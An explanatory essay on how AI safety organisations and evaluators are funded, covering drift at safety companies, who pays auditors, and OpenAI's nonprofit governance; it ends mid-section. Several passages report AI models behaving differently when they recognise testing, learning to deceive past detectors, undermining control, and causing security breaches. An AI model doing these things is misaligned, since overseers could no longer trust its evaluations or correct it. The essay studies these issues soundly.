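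Hobbhahn lists ways that customer demand could draw a safety company away from safety work. A company that sells safety tests to AI developers may find that those developers pay more for tests of their models' capabilities, or for simulated tasks for training new ones. A company that sells monitors may find that customers want them for measuring performance. The few leading AI developers may also be too small a market, so a safety company turns to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with extreme risk.

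He gave much the same warning for Apollo in 2023, when it was still deciding whether to become a company. An organisation might start a product to subsidise its research, then move its best people to the product because the company can't survive without it. By then it would be hard to turn back, because some investors would have joined only for the product and some staff would only want to ship products.

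One commenter on the 2026 essay recommended doing something close to this on purpose. Many successful startups change direction before they find a product that sells, so a safety company could build whatever sells first and return to safety a year later with more money and a bigger team. This might work if the founders keep control. They would still have to persuade investors who bought shares because of the first product, and staff who know how to make and sell it, to spend the profits on something less profitable.

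Hobbhahn is particularly worried about fooling himself. He writes that there is some argument that almost any choice of profit over safety helps safety in the long run. For example, selling tools for building capabilities might pay for more safety research, and sometimes it would. His essay can't establish how often this happens, and Apollo hasn't been a company long enough to provide much evidence.

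### If safer AI is more profitable

Good monitoring might also speed up AI. A commenter who was thinking of building safety monitors told Hobbhahn they worried the monitors would mainly make agents reliable enough for businesses to use, which would bring AI developers more revenue and make their boom less likely to collapse. The commenter suggested asking whether an AI company that cared about safety only when it affected profit would have its capabilities team build the same thing.

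Hobbhahn replied that good monitors would probably make AI applications more capable and effective, but were unlikely to advance the most advanced models. Hundreds of people at AI companies already work on that full time, and he doubted a monitor designed for another purpose would do more than they did. He also thought faster programming at ordinary companies did little harm. He judged the risk low and the benefits high.

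This answers only part of the objection, because a monitor can bring a model's developer more money without improving the model, and the commenter pointed out that the hundreds of employees aren't all working on monitors. Hobbhahn's reply is more convincing about one company than about a whole industry. If 25 banks each spend an extra $2 million a year on AI because they trust the engineers' software, AI companies receive an extra $50 million a year, which is tiny compared with the $190 billion that venture capitalists put into AI in 2025. But Hobbhahn also suggests that AI safety could become a huge market, much as IT security is about 5% to 10% of the IT market. An industry of that size could easily affect how fast businesses adopt AI.

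In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston, whose venture fund backs AI safety startups, credits cybersecurity companies with enabling the internet economy. He thinks safety startups will help people adopt AI in the same way, and he counts this as an advantage. But he doubts that purely profit-driven work will deal with the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence.

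The effect of selling a safety product depends heavily on what customers would have done without it. If a bank was going to run 10,000 AI agents anyway, buying monitoring software makes it safer. But if it would have run only 1,000 and the software makes it feel able to run 10,000, it becomes a much bigger customer for AI developers. The company selling the software has reason to look for banks of the second kind, because they gain more from it and will pay more.

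A charity that gave the same software away could also speed up AI, perhaps more, because more businesses would use it. So this is mostly an objection to certain projects, whatever their legal form. The form still matters because a charity can choose to serve users who would run risky agents anyway. It can also drop a project it comes to think is harmful without losing income from sales, and its grantmaker might even approve.

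A critic of a different essay, by BlueDot Impact, took the objection further and called AI's faults "an important brake" on its misuse, for example in mass surveillance. One of its authors doubted that fixing these faults would change much, since AI companies race for money and national security and don't need safety research as an excuse. That seems right about the companies' motives, but the race is profitable partly because customers are willing to pay.

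### Nonprofits that fail quietly

The critic was responding to BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* (2026), which argues that grantmakers steer badly too. BlueDot runs courses on AI risk and a programme for new founders, and one author was building a safety company, so both had some stake in the conclusion. According to the essay, a research group can keep going for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers of its thesis, without ever showing that anyone can use its work. Researchers also want papers at prestigious conferences, and their managers want bigger departments.

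BlueDot's remedy is to sell things. If nobody buys, a company has to change course or close, and its failure is visible. When nobody uses research, the failure goes unnoticed, and funders may keep paying for more. BlueDot even says that mission drift is "often a feature rather than a bug" if the original mission was a bad idea.

This argument has some merit. If the four engineers spent three years on a kind of sabotage that agents never commit, a customer's refusal to pay would help them. But the customer might also refuse because the sabotage hasn't happened yet, or because it would hurt somebody else. The essay opens with the claim that markets are terrible at pricing safety. If so, sales are weak evidence of whether safety work helps.

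Companies can also fail at their mission without anyone noticing. If the engineers' software sells well but misses most sabotage, the accounts will still show a success. A bankruptcy is easy to see, but it shows only that the business failed. The mission may have failed years earlier or not at all. BlueDot concedes that failure at a nonprofit usually just wastes time, while a company can fail more spectacularly by acquiring vast resources and misusing them.

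BlueDot's answer on secrecy has a similar gap. Companies have reason to hide what they learn, and BlueDot replies that hidden research is better than none. It adds that some companies give discoveries away, as Volvo did with its patent for the three-point seat belt. The reply depends on safety companies bringing in new people, not just taking them from nonprofits. Hobbhahn, however, says that the best people for this work are already at nonprofits and AI developers. When a researcher leaves a nonprofit that publishes everything for a company that doesn't, the public loses some findings.

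A for-profit company can also go without feedback. Coordinal Research, a for-profit startup that tried to automate AI safety experiments, raised $125,000 in 2025 and spent much of the next year building a platform that hardly anyone outside the company saw. In February 2026 its founder showed it to a friend, who couldn't work out the interface. The founder stopped soon afterwards, and later regretted building for himself without showing people the platform. A nonprofit with a few regular users would have learned more. Hobbhahn notes that nonprofits developed Inspect and Docent, two widely useful tools for testing and observing AI systems.

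Coordinal's founder thought neither investors nor grantmakers would pay for the work that was most needed. He found most of the safety startups that investors were willing to fund sold security software that sits between an AI model and its users. Nonprofits had to convince what was effectively one big funder, and he went up to six months without hearing from grantmakers while spending his own savings.

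### How safety companies have turned out

Another commenter on BlueDot's essay said that AI safety companies "almost inevitably" end up making things worse. The BlueDot author replied that he didn't know of enough examples to call it a pattern. The public record supports his caution. It covers only a handful of companies in detail, and nobody has compared them with similar nonprofits over the same years.

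Anthropic is the example of drift people usually give. Its founders started it as a safety company, and the BlueDot author agrees that it now clearly speeds up the development of the most capable AI. He also credits it with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Whether this counts as drift depends partly on whether one thinks a safety-minded company should build such models at all.

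The founders of Conjecture wanted to work out how to control advanced AI, and the company later built its own large language models. It planned to use these models as the basis for a design called Cognitive Emulation, which it hoped would make AI systems easier to audit. A critic could see building the language models as drift from the founders' goal, though the company could defend it as a necessary step. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He may have moved because the mission had become easier to pursue elsewhere, but he could have had other reasons.

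The public record is better for Goodfire, a company that sells tools for understanding what happens inside AI models. In an early statement, Goodfire said its mission was to "deeply understand and thoughtfully design" superintelligent AI. In a later one, it said it wanted to "build the next generation of safe and powerful AI". This seems like a step from studying AI towards making it, but mission statements are easy to rewrite and are weak evidence of what staff do.

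Goodfire's research is better evidence. Between February 11 and May 4, 2026, the company listed seven papers. Three clearly concern safety, including one on models that look safer because they recognise that they're being tested. The others include work on genetic variants, new materials and reducing hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make up. That range looks like the work of a company with several markets, though a nonprofit might also study genetics. In September Goodfire was still doing safety work, tracing unwanted behaviour in a model back to individual training examples, according to Ai2, the research institute whose open model it used.

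Critics were more worried about how Goodfire might use its tools. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding signs of deception, the model may have become honest or learned to deceive in a way the detector misses. After enough of this training, the detector would be useless. In early 2026 Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said he would support such methods for the most advanced models only if researchers found a strong solution to this problem. One critic asked him to rule out selling to the leading AI companies.

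McGrath declined to make that promise, but thought they were highly unlikely to be major customers. There are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and a deal big enough to matter would give them a reason to build the technology themselves. They may therefore be the hardest customers to build a business on, even though their AI poses the greatest risks. Yet McGrath also said that a good safety technique is worthless if nobody uses it when it counts, and admitted that he hadn't worked out how it would reach the models that mattered.

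The critic replied that the most likely route was for a leading company to buy Goodfire. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reported that OpenAI had considered buying it. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's own AI had caused security breaches. The prospect of such a sale can steer a company before anyone makes an offer, because founders and investors know which work a buyer would value.

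The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named Goodfire and Apollo among four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the four credible partners, although he thought OpenAI had fallen short of its promise to give assessors the access an employee has. So Goodfire and Apollo were still doing work close to their original purpose, even though investors could have pulled them towards easier markets. But Apollo had announced its change of form only ten months earlier, and the kind of drift Hobbhahn describes would probably take longer to show.

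Outsiders may also be slow to hear that a company has drifted from safety work. Goodfire used to ask its employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Some of these were secret, according to the critic, and McGrath said the company had since dropped the agreements from its standard paperwork. Employees are often the first to know that a company has moved its best people off safety work, so a funder who wants to detect drift early should ask whether they are free to say so.

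## Who pays the organisations that check AI companies

Outside evaluators can sometimes learn what an AI company's employees aren't free to say. But evaluators need money, and the company they examine is often the most willing to provide it. An evaluator that depends on this money has a reason to be lenient, whether it is a nonprofit or a for-profit.

Suppose the four engineers stop selling software to banks and start testing models for the companies that build the most capable AI. Five developers each pay them $1 million a year, of which $200,000 is profit, and each will probably hire them for four more years. The engineers find that one client's model sabotages tasks. If they report this bluntly, the chance that the client leaves rises from 10% to 50%. The client is worth $800,000 in future profit, so a blunt report would cost them $320,000 on average.

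Hiding the problem is risky too. If someone exposes the evaluator and all five clients leave, it loses $4 million. Reporting the problem is therefore the better financial choice if the chance of exposure is above 8%. With only one client, the evaluator would have just $800,000 to lose, and the chance would have to be above 40%. There are few frontier AI companies, so an evaluator that depends on their fees will always face some of this pressure.

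Nonprofit status makes staff less likely to hide the sabotage only if they have a conscience. If they value a dollar of surplus at 50 cents, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the gain from hiding it is worth half as much to them, but so are the clients they could lose. They would still hide it if the chance of exposure were below 8%. Now suppose hiding it also feels as bad to them as losing $100,000. At a company they would hide it if the chance of exposure were below 5.5%, and at a nonprofit if it were below 3%. If a donor paid them regardless of what they found, they would have no financial reason to hide it at either kind of organisation.

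Evaluations can also become too lenient without anyone lying. Evaluators may honestly disagree about how much sabotage is too much, and if developers can choose among them, the most lenient will get the most work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that changed who chose and paid these auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

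The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. The others were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, where we would expect invented numbers to fall. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

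The auditors were private businesses under both systems. Some worked under both at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them. So for-profit auditors can be honest if the companies they check neither choose nor pay them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeated measurements or the bonuses. AI evaluators would also be harder to supervise. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney, but two competent teams could test the same model for sabotage and disagree in good faith. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for a bad reading, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest audits.

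### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970 they charged investors for these ratings, and then they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, which is another example of the free-rider problem.

The two biggest credit rating agencies began charging bond issuers at different times, so researchers could compare them. Moody's was already doing so when Standard & Poor's (S&P) started in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was larger for issuers likely to pay higher fees. Both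 agencies were for-profit throughout, so legal form can't explain the change.

In the best-known failure, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded, according to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). Issuers' fees were one cause, but the agencies and many investors had also underestimated how far house prices could fall.

More competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that when a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. A rival with different customers seems to help more. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of companies became more informative after an agency that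 charged investors began to cover those companies. Evaluators paid by AI developers may similarly report more honestly if another evaluator, with different funders, examines the same models.

### Three nonprofits with different rules

METR has the strictest funding rules of the four evaluators compared here. Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office fund its work. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept gifts that frontier AI company employees make or direct. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was still open to gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

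METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It calls this free use "significant" and uses the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Developers can't threaten METR's salaries, but they could make its work more expensive by charging for the models, or stop it altogether by withdrawing access.

AI companies can also limit what METR publishes. In November 2026 METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's report raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. METR published this unwelcome finding, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds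 that it could help other developers move faster.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit think tank that works on standards for auditing AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded it. He said AVERI doesn't want to conduct audits itself, although it plans some pilots (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of work.

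The funders listed in Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* include several current and former employees of AI developers, but no AI developers. None of these donors was an executive when they gave, and no single donor provides most of AVERI's money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free credits for using their models.

AVERI's donors can have their own interests in auditing. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes standards for AI. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer values audits for checking whether companies follow those standards. It would gain if audits became common, which gives it a reason to support AVERI but not necessarily to want demanding audits.

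Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data and tests on AI progress, works for the companies it measures. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a pilot for Anthropic, and several projects for OpenAI. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it puts any profit into public research. When choosing projects, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything it can publish.

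One of Epoch's projects for OpenAI was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some mathematicians who had written problems didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the project or could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open. It now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

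Although OpenAI had paid Epoch, Epoch published a result the next year that was awkward for the company. OpenAI had announced that its o3 model scored above 25% on FrontierMath, but when Epoch tested the released version, it scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that the two tests may have used different problems and amounts of computing power, so the gap didn't prove that OpenAI had misled anyone.

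Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that this will give it more money if AI advances quickly, when its work would matter most. The shares are part of a diversified portfolio, and one test result is unlikely to change their value much. But they give Epoch a financial stake in the industry it measures, even when no AI company is paying it.

### Apollo inside OpenAI

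Apollo Research, now a public benefit corporation, differs from METR on payment. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), evaluators should receive fair pay, so Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay market rates. It won't accept fees that depend on the result. It accepts payment for its work from organisations it evaluates, but not grants or investments. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

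These rules prevent the most obvious ways to buy a result. But a client can still decline to hire Apollo again, so its evaluators may still think about future fees even when the current fee doesn't depend on what they find.

In November 2026 Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them or their successors. The team will look at training and internal use as well as finished models. The reason, according to Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that testers who saw only the final model could not have caught the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face, which arose early in development.

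OpenAI is probably paying for this work, because that is Apollo's usual arrangement, though Apollo allows exceptions. OpenAI's terms also vary between evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is sending staff to OpenAI too. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab and its staff take no payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

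Apollo had other sources of money before it became a company. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $2,178,700 grant to Apollo for general support, and the British government's AI institute hired it to design tests for deception.

Apollo is also building software that monitors AI agents. It would have more to lose by criticising a developer that bought this software. Accountants have faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal.

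The table compares the four evaluators.

| Organisation | Form | What it accepts from AI developers | Other sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Free use of models, but no money | Foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute, a European AI Office contract |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | Offers of model credits; no developer is on its list of funders | Foundations, individuals (including some AI company staff), an AI insurer |
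| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Fees for evaluations, benchmarks and other work | Mostly Coefficient Giving; fees from other clients |
| Apollo Research | PBC | Generally, market-rate fees for its work | Philanthropic grants and a government contract in its early years |

### What the evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI can influence its evaluators in ways other than payment. It chose the four groups, which also include METR and Goodfire. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Under Gujarat's new system, by contrast, the plants didn't choose their auditors.

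OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So although Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI can stop it from publishing some of its most important results.

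Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the actual access was very narrow. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

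Apollo and Transluce did get the right to tell the public about these limits. Suppose Apollo wanted to check 100 suspicious training runs and OpenAI let it see 20. A report that found no sabotage in those 20 would mislead readers who thought Apollo had seen all 100. If Apollo can disclose the number, readers can at least judge how much to rely on the result. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints directly to the committee.

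Goodfire, by contrast, will examine the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and reports that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it. Legal form matters here because the owners of a for-profit evaluator can become rich by selling it to a company it examines, whereas nobody owns shares in METR or Transluce that OpenAI could buy. But AI companies can still hire a nonprofit's staff, and an evaluator who hopes for such a job may also avoid making trouble.

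### The case for charging AI companies

The strictest rules may produce the most trustworthy evaluators but too few of them. AVERI's planned budget comes to about $464,000 a year per employee. At that rate, a team of 20 at each of six companies would cost $56 million a year, well above Redwood's $36 million grant. The developers could easily pay this, which seems fairer than asking charities to pay for checks on some of the world's richest companies.

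Fees could also be steadier than grants. Apollo wrote after its first year that securing funding had taken more time and effort than it expected. A developer that needs every new model evaluated can sign a multi-year contract, which lets the evaluator hire before it knows what next year's grants will be. But a large client can leave as suddenly as a donor, and is more likely to leave after an unfavourable report.

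The argument that payment brings better access is weaker. A contract can give an evaluator a legal right to see certain records without involving a fee. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Mowshowitz quotes terms under which METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce has also gained inside access to OpenAI without taking payment.

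Someone other than the developer could also pay for the audit or insist on one. Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and businesses buying AI might demand audits. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a good reason to hire a strict auditor. But if a bank paid for an audit, other banks could use the result for free, a problem that investors who once bought credit ratings also faced. Insurers may also care little about harms their policies don't cover, including catastrophes too large for anyone to insure.

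Under a system like Gujarat's, developers could fund evaluators without choosing them. If six companies each paid $10 million a year into a fund, the $60 million would cover about 130 evaluators at AVERI's cost per employee. An independent body could assign the evaluators and repeat some of their tests. With so few qualified groups, it probably couldn't assign them entirely at random, but it could still prevent a developer from dismissing an evaluator for writing a critical report.

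Brundage has proposed a related body for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors. His version could issue fines or take away an auditor's accreditation. He worries that without it, auditors might produce many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

### Six companies need auditors by December 31

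This market may soon grow quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, they will form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until January 31 to put in place minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

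The deadlines add dates to an accord that the companies reached with President Trump in September. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory framework. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor then found very little or took years to report.

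OpenAI has come closest to publicly naming its auditors. Mowshowitz notes that it presents its work with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. But these are short pilots on particular questions, and at least one of the four isn't taking any money. If OpenAI counts them as its external auditor, it will be using the word "hire" rather loosely.

Other companies could hire existing accounting, testing and cybersecurity firms, which Brundage told Kahn could move into AI auditing. These firms have staff and experience with contracts, but few people know both how to audit and how frontier models work, and AI companies also try to hire those people. With less than a month left, a developer might reasonably choose whichever auditor is available, or it might use the shortage as an excuse to choose an undemanding one. The contracts would help outsiders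 judge which had happened, especially if they showed who could dismiss the auditor and whether it could publish its findings.

### Donors can distort findings too

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still has to satisfy its other funders. Epoch AI lists $50.1 million in gifts, of which $47.8 million (about 96%) came from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. The list leaves out small gifts and doesn't give the amounts Epoch earned from clients, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower. Still, losing Coefficient would probably hurt Epoch far more than losing OpenAI as a client.

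Coefficient also funds AVERI and used to fund Apollo. The investor Geoff Ralston has given to both AVERI and METR. If these donors share a mistaken belief about which risks matter, several evaluators may neglect the same problem, even though they have separate boards and publish separate reports. Much of the money that may soon be available to donors also depends on AI companies' share prices.

Donors' money probably biases evaluators in the opposite direction from developers' fees. Someone who gives because they fear AI may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding models safe. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tests and finds something worrying in one. A developer would like the report to emphasise the nine reassuring results, while a worried donor might be more interested in the worrying one. Nobody has measured either bias in AI evaluators, so we can't assume that the two cancel out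 when an evaluator has both kinds of funder.

METR has a wider range of donors than Epoch, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It bans gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, so as Anthropic's staff start giving away their shares, METR will have to refuse more money that AVERI could accept. If the ban covered only current employees, METR could still take money from someone who left Anthropic last month and might still have most of their wealth in its shares.

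Having more donors would help, but a single donor can also remove some of the pressure. Apollo refuses fees that depend on what it finds, and a foundation could likewise promise that its grants won't depend on the findings. It could commit three years of funding before the first test and state in writing that a reassuring result won't count against renewal. The evaluator could then report that a model seems safe without worrying about losing its funding.

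## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a company

Transluce can take complaints about OpenAI to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation because the Foundation, a charity, controls the company. OpenAI's founders wanted both a charity's loyalty to its mission and investors' money, and they have tried three legal structures since 2015. The last two put a charity in charge of a business that needed far more capital than donors would give. This has often left the charity's board with formal power over people it needed to keep.

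### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors eventually gave about $130 million. Musk supplied $38 million of that, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

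This wasn't nearly enough to pay for the computing power that larger models needed. The founders discussed adding a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control, either through a majority stake or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board.

In 2019 the nonprofit created a "capped-profit" company that it controlled. Investors could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of their investment. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and later investors were to have lower caps. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

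An early investor who put in $10 million, for example, had a cap of $1 billion. The investor would keep all of a $400 million share of the profits. If the share came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the rest. So the cap cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. The founders thought this could happen, because a company that built AGI might capture a large part of the world economy.

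The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. OpenAI warned investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those directors couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission conflicted. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 anyway, and in 2023 it agreed to invest about $10 billion more.

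### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They didn't need anyone's permission. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public did.

The directors had the power to remove Altman, but they couldn't stop employees from leaving with him. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board. Five days after the dismissal OpenAI announced Altman's return,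 and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

If the directors had held firm, most of the researchers might have gone to Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and had no duty to put OpenAI's mission first. The charity would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while the work it was supposed to oversee continued at Microsoft. So the board's power was weak, even if the board had good reasons for using it.

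The board also explained very little, so employees may simply have thought its decision was wrong. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. One badly explained dismissal doesn't show that a charity will always lose such a dispute. But any charity that controls a company should ask where the staff could go if they disagreed with it, and what they would lose by staying.

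### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's need for money kept growing, and investors used this to press it to become a more ordinary company. Those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank later reserved the right to invest much less if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run its business, without the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit would own shares and fund work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), signed by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, explains that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The press reported that the nonprofit's shares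 would be worth about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation, or 9% at the valuation it was then discussing with new investors.

Musk had already sued to stop OpenAI from abandoning its nonprofit origins. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board turned him down, but an offer more than three times as large made the $30 billion look low. In April twelve former employees filed a brief supporting his case, and critics wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

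The attorneys general of Delaware and California were better placed than any of these opponents to stop the plan, because both states supervised OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case were all of humanity. She opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. Her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, described his review as a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

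On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, although it still planned to remove the profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI had other reasons to compromise, including Musk's lawsuit, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the attorneys general. But OpenAI needed their agreement, not Musk's, to finish the deal safely.

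### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The company became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments. The table, which draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows how the new structure differs from the previous one and from the abandoned plan.

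| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety decisions |
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | At best, directors balance the two | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions; otherwise directors balance the two |
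| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond its powers over safety and directors |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Through the nonprofit's control of the company | Almost none over the company | Over the nonprofit's use of its powers, and over the written commitments |

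#### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself or change its stated mission.

Other shareholders can't appoint directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's certificate of incorporation lets them remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the company had nine directors, they could remove three this year and three next year, and the Foundation would choose each replacement.

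The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares, and would then lose most of its powers. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. An attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court, because the notice requirement gives the state no veto.

#### Safety decisions

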